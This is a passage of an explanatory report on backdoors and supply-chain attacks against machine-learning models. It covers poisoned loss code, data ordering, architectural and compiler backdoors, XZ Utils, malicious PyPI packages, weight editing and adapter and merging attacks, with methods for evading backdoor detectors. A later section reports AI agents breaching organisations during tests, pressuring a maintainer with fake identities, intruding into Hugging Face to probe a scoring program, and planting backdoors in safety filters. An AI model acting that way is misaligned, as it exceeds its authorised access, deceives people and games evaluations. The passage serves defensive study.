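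| Read a two-digit number | Pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The face-counting model shows that a payload can be very different from the task the user wanted done. When the trigger is present, the model outputs a number that encodes which of four chosen people is in the picture, rather than how many people are in it. Anyone who can see the published attendance figures can read this code. The attacker does not need to do anything after training to activate the film-review backdoor, because reviewers trigger it when they mention the director.

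The benefit of automatic balancing is less clear. The number-reading model had two backdoors, one to multiply the digits and one to add them. With three equal, fixed coefficients, it scored 94.5% on its normal task and 94.0% and 93.1% on the two backdoors. With automatic balancing, the scores were 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%. The researchers put the gain on the normal task at 3% or more, but their printed figures show a gain of 1.6 points. Equal coefficients did nearly as well here, so the balancing mainly protects an attacker against a task where an equal split works badly.

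Ordinary software tests would not catch any of this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in the three most popular repositories built on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the array of numbers), which the altered code leaves unchanged. A test of the loss's value would be harder to write because training on graphics processors is partly random. The backdoored model also passes an accuracy test on clean data, as the table shows. To save computing time, the malicious code can stay inactive until training is nearly finished, so a short test run on a fresh model might never execute it. The extra computation slows training, but users would have to know how long training should take on their hardware to notice.

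To evade two kinds of backdoor detector, the researchers added a third term to the training loss that penalised the model for showing the signs each detector relies on. Both detectors then missed the backdoor, which still worked more than 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by less than one percentage point.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that uses the computational graph, a record of every operation that led to the loss. PyTorch already keeps this record to compute gradients. The backdoor loss requires another run through the model, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert can build the graph from clean code, check it and sign it, and the user's program can then compare the actual graph with the signed one. It has to do so at every training step, because the attack can succeed even if it acts on only some of them. The defence would fail if the malicious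 code could update the model without changing the graph, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to do that. It also protects only against tampering that happens after the expert has checked the code. If the method's own author planted the backdoor and supplied the graph, the signed version would include the extra branch.

They also point out that anyone who reads the loss code carefully can see the attack. A paper's author could make it harder to notice by proposing a new loss function with several terms, since a reader would then expect extra terms.

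### The order of clean data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes only how the examples reach the model, leaving the loss, the examples and the labels intact. Training programs shuffle the data and feed it to the model in batches. Users rarely check that the shuffle is random, and an attacker could tamper with it through many components, including the sampling code, the storage system and the disk.

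A calculation with two batches shows why the order matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting weights θ, let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives, and let η be the step size. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁. The second step then starts from a slightly different place, where the second batch's gradient is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both steps the weights are

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

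If the batches were swapped, the last term would be η²H₁g₂. The difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but a full pass through the data contains many pairs, and an attacker can arrange the batches so that the differences add up.

The simplest use of this is sabotage. Shumailov and colleagues sorted examples by how badly a second, smaller model did on them, and rebuilt the batches in that order. On a standard set of small photographs, the target model's best accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. It reached that peak in the first pass through the data, when the attacker was only observing and had not started reordering. When the team changed the order of the batches but not their contents, accuracy fell to about 79%. On a set of news articles, this second method made almost no difference.

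Planting a backdoor takes more work. The attacker makes up a batch of triggered pictures with the wrong labels and computes the gradient it would produce. Then they search the genuine data for a batch whose gradient is nearly the same:

minimise ‖∇L(triggered batch) − ∇L(genuine batch)‖.

Training updates the weights using only the gradient, so a genuine batch whose gradient closely matches that of a poisoned batch moves the weights in almost the same direction. The model learns to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data. Shumailov and colleagues found such batches with a crude search, drawing 300 random batches and keeping the closest match.

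The attack's results varied widely. With a flag-like trigger and access to the model's own gradients, it produced the chosen label on 91% of triggered pictures, with a standard deviation of 13 points. When the attackers had to estimate the gradients from a second model, the best result was 68%, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and other batch sizes gave 56% and 49%. A trigger made of nine white lines worked 34% of the time at best with access to the gradients and about 18% without, compared with the roughly 10% that a clean model scores by chance. Putting poisoned pictures in the training set worked more than 99% of the time.

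The backdoor version chooses which examples go into each batch as well as their order. Some examples may appear repeatedly and others never, which a log of the examples used would reveal. The variants that use every example exactly once damaged the models, but Shumailov and colleagues did not use them to plant backdoors. They recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A developer could do this by recording the seed that generates the shuffle and checking the actual batches against it.

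Nobody appears to have published a direct follow-up on a large language model. Order also matters in attacks that do add poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that such examples worked best in fine-tuning when spread evenly through training.

### The architecture

Retraining a published model from random weights on clean data removes any backdoor in the original weights, but not one in the architecture, the definition of which layers the network has and how they connect. Researchers often copy these definitions from one another's repositories. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, note that even standard networks circulate in several versions, with small differences that affect performance, so a version with a backdoor would hardly stand out.

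They made two changes to an image-recognition network. The first was an extra connection that carries the original picture past most of the layers to a point near the output. The second was a detector at the end of that connection, built only from fixed operations, with no weights that training could adjust. The detector looks for a small checkerboard of black and white pixels. If x is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, it computes

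A = average of (eˣ − 1)¹⁰ × average of (e⁻ˣ − 1)¹⁰

over each three-by-three patch. (The constants here are the ones the researchers give for a simpler version of the detector.) A white pixel contributes about 224 to the first average and 0.01 to the second, a black pixel the reverse, and a mid-grey pixel nothing to either. For a plain white patch, A is about 2. For a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels, it is about 12,400. The network adds this number to the signals in its later layers, where it drowns out everything the network has worked out about the picture.

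Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a backdoor into a network's architecture and trained the network from scratch 50 times to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. Putting the trigger, a checkerboard pattern, in a corner of the picture cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. In the examples they show, the network labelled every face as Will Smith. Backdoors planted through poisoned data or edited weights did not survive the same retraining. The altered architecture also made the networks somewhat less accurate on clean pictures.

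This durability leaves the attacker with less control. Without knowing the weights that the user's training will produce, they can't predict which wrong answer the flood of large numbers will cause, so nobody could have chosen Will Smith in advance. The extra connection also has to run from input to output without passing through any trainable layer. If it passed through one, or if ordinary pictures often set off the detector, training would cancel the backdoor. Reviewers can look for such a connection, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has one. This rule is harder to apply to networks designed by automated search, whose wiring is irregular anyway. When the team used automated search to find backdoored architectures, the effects were weak, and nearly all disappeared after a few rounds of fine-tuning.

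Later researchers have found payloads that don't depend on predicting the weights. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) concerns language models on shared servers that process several users' requests together as a batch. The altered architecture checks the start of each prompt for a trigger. If it finds one, it copies data from one user's place in the batch to another's, so the attacker can replace the answer that a stranger receives. This copying works the same way whatever the weights are. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle both pictures and text. The attacker alters a shared component, such as the text encoder, and needs no access to the victim's data or prompts. These models combine several modules, which makes their structure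 harder to inspect.

It is hard to say how well current detectors would work against any of these. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark includes backdoors of this kind with the malicious parts marked.

### The compiler

Before a model runs on a phone or a server, a program called a compiler usually translates it into fast code for that hardware. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned in 1984 that a compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this attack on neural networks in *ImpNet* (2022).

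Researchers modified TVM, a popular machine-learning compiler, so that it added a small trigger detector to every model it compiled. If the detector finds the trigger, the compiled model outputs the attacker's answer; otherwise it outputs its normal answer. In their tests, the attack succeeded every time and did not change accuracy on clean inputs. The training data, weights and architecture are all clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

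A tester is unlikely to stumble on the trigger. For text, it can be a pattern in the gaps between repeated uses of a common word such as "and". With seven gaps of up to nine words or word pieces each, there are

9⁷ ≈ 4.8 million

possible patterns, or about 22 bits. The team searched Wikipedia for theirs and found no match. For images, the trigger is a barely visible pattern in a patch of ten by ten pixels with three colour values each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possibilities.

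The backdoor leaves traces in the compiled program. In one language model, it added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, within a program several times that size. Clifford and colleagues think an inspector could find it only if they knew exactly what to look for. The image trigger is fragile, and compressing the picture or adding random noise might disable it. A user could run the model twice, once with noise added to the input, and compare the answers. This doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger might defeat it.

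The attacker has to control the compiler. They could distribute a doctored copy, or write support for a new kind of chip and offer it to an existing compiler project. The second route works only if the project's reviewers miss the malicious code. Clifford and colleagues expect that only a line-by-line reading would find it, because automated checkers look for programming errors and the added code contains none.

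*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not need a dishonest compiler. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers rearrange operations for speed, which introduces tiny differences, about one part in a million or less in these tests. The team built models that amplify such a difference when the trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases, and usually 100%, across six image models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Testing a model only before compilation can therefore miss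 the backdoor.

In this attack, the attacker has to publish the model itself, and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. In three models, fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

The same paper reports "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face, but these are more like the flaws in any clean model than like backdoors. The researchers searched for inputs on which a model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, so that a rounding difference could change its answer. They then removed as much of each input as they could while keeping the effect. The parts of the picture that remained were fairly large, and nobody had planted the weaknesses.

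### Research whose claims are the weapon

The attacks described so far all involve malicious code, but an attacker could also publish code that faithfully implements a method they know to be weak. Suppose a researcher releases a backdoor detector knowing that it misses a certain kind of trigger. Tarn Mutual, the insurer, scans its claims model with the detector, gets a clean result and deploys the model with more confidence than if it had not scanned it. Someone who designs a benchmark has similar influence, because they choose which backdoors detectors are tested on. Today's benchmarks leave out architectural backdoors, so a detector can top them without being tested on one. This omission is probably innocent, but it would look the same if it were deliberate.

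Cryptography offers a documented precedent. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it among four recommended generators in a standard published around June 2006. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. From a secret number s, the generator computes

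output = x(sQ) and next secret = x(sP),

where x() takes a point's first coordinate. It drops 16 bits of the output before releasing the rest.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits and so obtain the point sQ among the candidates. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the first coordinate of sP is the next secret. The following output shows which candidate was right, and from then on they can predict every number that the generator produces. Nobody can feasibly compute d from P and Q alone, but whoever generated the points could have chosen d first.

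Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, presented this mathematical result publicly in 2007. The standard gave no account of how Q had been generated that would rule out such a choice. Despite the warning, the generator, which had been the default in RSA's widely used security library BSAFE since 2004, remained so until 2013, and NIST withdrew it only in 2014.

The evidence of intent came from press reports. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator its default. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. Most cryptographers accept that the NSA chose the points so as to know d, but this remains an inference. Nobody has published the d for those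 points, and there is no public proof that the agency ever used it to read anyone's messages.

Cryptographers try to prevent this with "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers, which are constants taken from a source that leaves the designer little choice, such as the first digits of π. Machine-learning papers also contain many unexplained choices, including random seeds, pretrained components and the examples in a test set. Shumailov and colleagues' advice about recording the randomness behind training batches applies the same principle. The principle would be harder to apply to a whole training method, since designers usually choose settings by trying many and keeping what works.

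A weak defence also differs from Dual_EC_DRBG in who can exploit it. Only someone who knows d can use the flaw in the generator, so its designer could recommend it to their own side at little risk. Anyone who finds a blind spot in a backdoor detector can exploit it, including the designer's rivals. The blind spot is also useful only if someone supplies a model with a backdoor that the detector misses, and the designer has little control over who will use the detector. These limits make a deliberately weak defence less attractive as a weapon, but it would take little more work than an ordinary paper, and its author could easily claim that the weakness was a mistake.

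There is no publicly confirmed case of a machine-learning paper published to plant a weakness in other people's systems, but this is limited reassurance. Published AI defences have often failed when other researchers retested them, so a deliberate weakness would be hard to tell from an honest mistake. A failed replication would show only that the method was weak. Proving intent would take internal documents, a confession or evidence that the author had used the flaw.

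## Malicious contributors, compromised packages and insiders

It is easier to prove that someone sabotaged a program than that someone wrote a dishonest paper. Open-source projects record each change with a date and a name, and investigators can analyze malicious code to see what it does. As a result, several attacks on shared software are known in detail, although few of them affected an AI model.

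### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools that many Linux systems include. In 2021 its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October that year, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, which also look harmless in hindsight. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the next two and a half years from public emails and the project's records.

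In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, and in May someone called Dennis Ens joined in. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and little time. Ens sympathized, told Collin to be aware of his limits and suggested that he pass the project on. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control. By the end of 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Tan could change the code directly. Tan first published a release in March 2023.

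Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, inside files that looked like test data. Developers test compression libraries on damaged and unusual files. According to the project's long-standing notes, many of these were made by hand, so nobody expected to find readable source code for them. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. The downloadable package included a script that unpacked the hidden code when a Linux distributor built the software. This script was not in the public repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it.

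The real target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use the XZ library itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributors had modified OpenSSH so that it loaded the library indirectly. The backdoor took over a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys. An attacker could then send a hidden command at the start of a connection, and the server would run it without requiring a login. Everyone else could log in as usual, just as a backdoored model gives normal answers when its trigger is absent.

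The backdoor slowed logins, and Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that failed logins on his Debian test system took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and used a lot of processing power. He also remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund says he first suspected Debian's copy of the package and then found that the original was compromised. He alerted Debian privately on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the release and 29 months after Tan's first patch, and published his findings the next day.

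By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, along with openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that is continually updated with new software. Freund appears to have found it before anyone could use it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Freund thought it unlikely that somebody had hijacked an honest maintainer's account, because Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the memory errors on several mailing lists.

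The discovery depended a lot on luck. In late February another developer had proposed a change to Linux that would have stopped OpenSSH from loading the XZ library and so defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this made the attacker hurry. If he is right, an attacker with more time might have removed the delay that gave the backdoor away.

XZ is not AI software, but AI projects have the same weak points. They depend on small packages with few maintainers, and they distribute large files that nobody can read. Tan could add the malicious test files without anyone examining them closely because many such files have no readable source code. Language model weights have no readable source code either, and their files are many thousands of times larger.

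### The hypocrite commits study

Tan spent more than a year earning the right to change the code. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota had earlier studied whether a stranger could do similar damage with one small patch. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* describes their study of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone can submit a patch to the kernel by email.

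Their method relies on vulnerabilities usually needing several conditions at once. In a "use-after-free" bug, a program releases, or frees, a piece of memory and then keeps using it, even though an attacker may have since filled it with something else. The bug needs code that frees the memory, code that uses it, and a way for the use to happen after the freeing. The researchers' tools found more than 6,000 places in the kernel where some but not all of these conditions held. Maintainers generally refuse patches for such places because they are not yet bugs. An attacker can therefore look for a real, minor bug nearby and send a patch that fixes it but also supplies the missing condition. Wu and Lu called this a hypocrite commit (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

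Honest programmers do the same thing by accident. In one case that Wu and Lu describe, a patch added a single line to release a device after an error, which is normally good practice. Another function was already freeing the same memory, and the resulting vulnerability stayed in the kernel for five years. The researchers collected 138 vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced, 9.8% of the kernel vulnerabilities whose origin they could trace. They estimated that maintainers caught only about 19% of use-after-free bugs when the patch involved code running in parallel. That estimate covers only honest mistakes, and reviewers would probably do worse against somebody who chose the spot on purpose.

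In August 2020 the researchers emailed kernel developers three flawed patches, each less than five lines long, without saying that this was research. Wu and Lu (2020) write in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would point out the bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and send a correct one. They reported that this worked in all three cases and that no flawed patch entered the kernel's code.

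The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, later reviewed the patches. According to its programme committee's statement, IEEE S&P (2021), the researchers had sent five patches from two anonymous accounts. They had sent one by accident, and another turned out to be correct, so the developers accepted it. The developers accepted none of the three flawed patches, but their reasons did not always involve the planted bugs. The committee called the paper's description of the experiment ambiguous and in places misleading, and said the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

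Three patches are too few to say much about the kernel's defences either. If each flawed patch independently had a chance p of getting in, the probability of all three failing would be (1 − p)³, which is still 5% when p is 0.63. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a very strict review process to one that lets through more than half of such patches.

When Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, before anyone had examined the results, several security researchers objected that he and Wu had experimented on people without their consent. They set out the complaint in a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. Wu and Lu had not consulted their university's ethics board beforehand because they believed they were studying a process, not people. The conference asked them to consult it. The board decided that the work was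 not human-subjects research, and the paper stayed on the programme.

The dispute resumed in April 2021, when members of the same group sent the kernel a new batch of bad patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, banned the whole university from contributing. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that Kroah-Hartman was assuming these patches were also sent in bad faith, when they were just poor.

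The kernel's developers then rechecked every earlier contribution they could link to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that, of 435 commits, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and 25 had contained errors that later patches fixed. The rest no longer mattered, predated the research group or were removed at the author's request. Lu said in an email that every patch the group sent before August 2020 was in good faith, a claim that Cook (2021) quotes and accepts in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. So about 15% of these accepted commits had unintended faults, and a deliberate bug would be hard to pick out among so many accidental ones.

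The April dispute also led the conference to investigate the paper. Its committee examined the patches and also found that the researchers had not given the ethics board enough detail about the experiment. The committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects in the strict sense, but agreed that the study violated the Menlo Report, the main American ethics guidelines for computer research. It thought the researchers could have learned as much from a simulated project, with much less risk of harm. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the committee could vote on retracting it, and apologised for wasting the maintainers' time.

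Some developers thought the outrage was excessive. One LWN reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. Another replied that somebody senior at the company has approved those emails, while nobody responsible for the kernel had approved the patches. Wu and Lu wrote in their withdrawal letter that they should have gone to the community's leaders first. The leaders could then have approved a test and kept it realistic by not telling individual reviewers when it would happen.

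### Packages that AI developers install

Attackers who target the software behind AI systems have mostly bypassed code review. Python programmers install packages by name from a public index called PyPI, so an attacker who can publish under a package's name reaches every machine that installs or updates that package.

In December 2022 an attacker did this to PyTorch, the machine-learning toolkit, without breaking into anything. PyTorch's developers publish an experimental "nightly" version, which needed a package called torchtriton kept on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer gave PyPI priority. People who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. PyTorch's developers learned of it on 30 December. According to them, the malicious program ran only if the user's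 code loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch does not do by default. The program collected files and system details and sent them to an outside server, according to the security company Wiz (2022). Its creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data.

Two years later, an attacker took control of the release process at Ultralytics, which makes a popular package for image recognition. The attacker first compromised the automated workflow that builds the package, then obtained the token (a kind of password for programs) that lets the project publish on PyPI. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four infected versions and says that the attacker exploited no flaw in PyPI itself. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first version appeared on 4 December 2024 and stayed up for about 12 hours. A second appeared three and a half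 hours after the first was removed and stayed up for an hour. Two days later the attacker uploaded two more directly to PyPI. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, attributes the last two uploads to the project's failure to replace tokens that the attacker already had.

Users found the Ultralytics attack by noticing that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and that their processors were running at 100%. A cryptocurrency miner was causing the load. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) identify it as XMRig in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

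In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Programmers use this package to reach many companies' language models through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold valuable access keys. The maintainers traced the stolen credentials to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they ran when building the package. The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. A bug made the code start more and more copies of itself, and a developer whose computer ran out of memory investigated the cause. PyPI blocked both versions within hours.

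There is no public evidence that the attacker changed a model in any of these three cases. Two attackers took data, and the third used other people's computers to make money. This is probably what most attackers want, because a stolen key has immediate value. A backdoor in a model is useful to the attacker only if the victim deploys the model and the attacker can get the trigger to it.

Attacks that disrupt users' computers may also be more likely to be found. Users noticed the XZ, Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks because their computers slowed down or crashed. Someone with the Ultralytics attacker's access could instead have altered the code that computes the training loss, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did in their experiments. That would have slowed training somewhat, but it would not have kept idle machines busy or contacted an outside server. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker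 evidence that no one has quietly changed training code than it would be for mining or theft.

If stolen credentials include a model hub token with upload permission, the thief can later replace a company's published weights with a doctored copy under the company's own name. After such a theft, the developer needs to cancel the credentials and check which files the thief could have changed with them.

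### The ByteDance intern

An insider can alter training directly, without a stolen token. The best-known public case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models in a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. According to an internal notice that Chinese media reported in November, the intern wrote and altered code in June and July to attack the team's training jobs, over a grievance about how the team allocated resources.

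Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial projects, online services and large AI models were unaffected. It then sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), far less than the rumoured losses. Neither a judgment nor the technical evidence appears to be public, so outsiders can't check either side's account of the damage.

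In December 2024, while the lawsuit was pending, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave a best-paper award to a paper on image generation whose first author was the former intern. An unsigned open letter urged the research community to reconsider the award and accused him of tampering with colleagues' code and model weights. The accusations concerned other people's projects rather than the paper's scientific content, which was the basis for the award.

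ByteDance describes sabotage, with no trigger or hidden payload. Colleagues are more likely to notice failing training jobs than a backdoor. ByteDance has not said publicly how it identified the intern, so it isn't clear whether the same checks would have caught someone who changed the training code without disrupting anything.

### AI agents as contributors

In 2026 AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, began to do some of these things themselves. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest test dated from April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The route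 was similar to the one in the PyTorch case, but no person had decided to attack the people who installed the package.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer who had rejected its code. Whoever was behind Jia Tan seems to have done the same to Collin in 2022, by hand and over several months. An agent can write patches, complaints and replies much faster, and one operator could run many agents against many projects. Most volunteers who maintain small packages have no practical way to tell whether complaints from several users come from different people.

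In the largest of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model hub that many AI developers download from. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

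People who download from Hugging Face most need to know whether the agents altered any of the models or datasets stored there. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Agents with that aim had reason to read files and little reason to change them, but that doesn't rule out changes. This evidence confirms an intrusion into a model hub, but not tampering with models or data. A developer who recorded a file's hash before 11 July can compare it with the current version's hash. If they differ and the publisher has announced no update, the developer should ask the publisher why before using the file.

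## Tampered open-weight models and the files shipped with them

A matching hash offers no protection when the publisher is the attacker, or when an attacker copies a well-known model, changes it and uploads it under a similar name.

Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated this kind of impersonation in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its staff edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account named "EleuterAI", without the "h". On ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so a user who compared the two scores would have seen nothing odd.

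### Changing the weights

Mithril used an editing method called ROME, which changes a single matrix. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A matrix W multiplies a vector k that represents a subject, such as the first Moon landing, and the result Wk carries facts about that subject to later layers. To make the matrix return a new vector v* for one subject k*, the editor replaces it with

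W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*.

Here C is a matrix that summarises the subject vectors found in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other subject k, the output shifts by (v* − Wk*) times uᵀk / uᵀk*, which is close to zero when k has little in common with k*. This is why the model could be wrong about the Moon landing and still answer most other questions as before.

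Editing weights this way used to take some expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do the editing. Each agent received a model that reads pictures and text, some sample pictures and written instructions to make the model produce a chosen output when a visual pattern was present, without changing anything else. The instructions presented this as a harmless editing task and banned training. The agents inspected the weights, worked out how a signal from the picture could reach the output, changed some of the weights and submitted the result to a scoring program that tested it on pictures the agents had not seen. They often repurposed neurons that were inactive on normal inputs, which limited the side effects.

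Three of the target models were content filters that classify pictures as safe or unsafe. With the trigger present, the filters gave the attacker's chosen answer 93% to 100% of the time. On one benchmark, Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.67 on clean pictures before Opus edited it and 0.68 afterward. The trigger changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels, too little for a person to see. The agents changed as few as three weights per million and used less than $30 of computing per model. A safety filter stopped Mythos while it was working on one of the models, but Opus finished the same job. Edits made this cheaply may also be easy to detect, since another agent that only inspected the weights flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

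An attacker can tamper with a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples, without understanding its weights. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then tried a harmful payload, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

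This was a demonstration rather than a controlled study, and Digital Trends reports no attack success rate to compare with published results. The $100 doesn't cover the harder part of a real attack, getting people to use the model. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, had reached the same conclusion after testing 23 language models.

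The same method often works on several models. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted one backdoor in five open-weight models with different architectures, using one small fine-tune for each. The trigger was a concept the model had to recognise from many small cues. Such triggers are harder to train because the model can learn to respond to the wrong cue, but they leave no fixed phrase for a defender to search for.

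An attacker can also publish a malicious adapter without changing the base model. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) adds only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hobbyists can easily train and share files this small, so users download adapters from people they know nothing about.

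Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, used adapters to plant backdoors that respond to writing style. In their hypothetical scenario, a company's assistant drafts replies to incoming email, and when an attacker sends an email in the chosen style, the assistant adds a link to the attacker's website to its draft. Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning was unreliable for long answers, so the team added a loss term that rewarded the link when the style was present and penalised it otherwise. This raised the success rate by around 30% on average. On tasks the attacker had not prepared for, a Bible-style trigger worked at least 97.0% of the time on every model, with a false trigger rate of at most 2.5%.

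A support request in biblical prose would surprise any employee who read it. The team also tried less conspicuous styles, including legal writing, but a company that receives letters from lawyers would soon trigger that backdoor by accident.

Merging gives an attacker another way in. Hobbyists combine several fine-tuned versions of one base model θ₀ by adding up their changes:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

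If five people contribute and each contribution is given a weight λ of 0.2, the merged model contains only a fifth of the change that planted the backdoor, which is often too little for the backdoor to work. In *BadMerging* (2024), Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor to withstand this shrinking, so that one malicious contributor could compromise the merged model without knowing the λ values or controlling the other contributions.

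Anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or merges a backdoored model starts with the backdoor already in it. Many users also download a version made by someone other than the original developer. Companies usually publish weights at full precision, and volunteers convert them to smaller files that run on ordinary computers. Each conversion gives another person an opportunity to tamper with the model, and most users never check who made their version.

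### Backdoors that wait for the user

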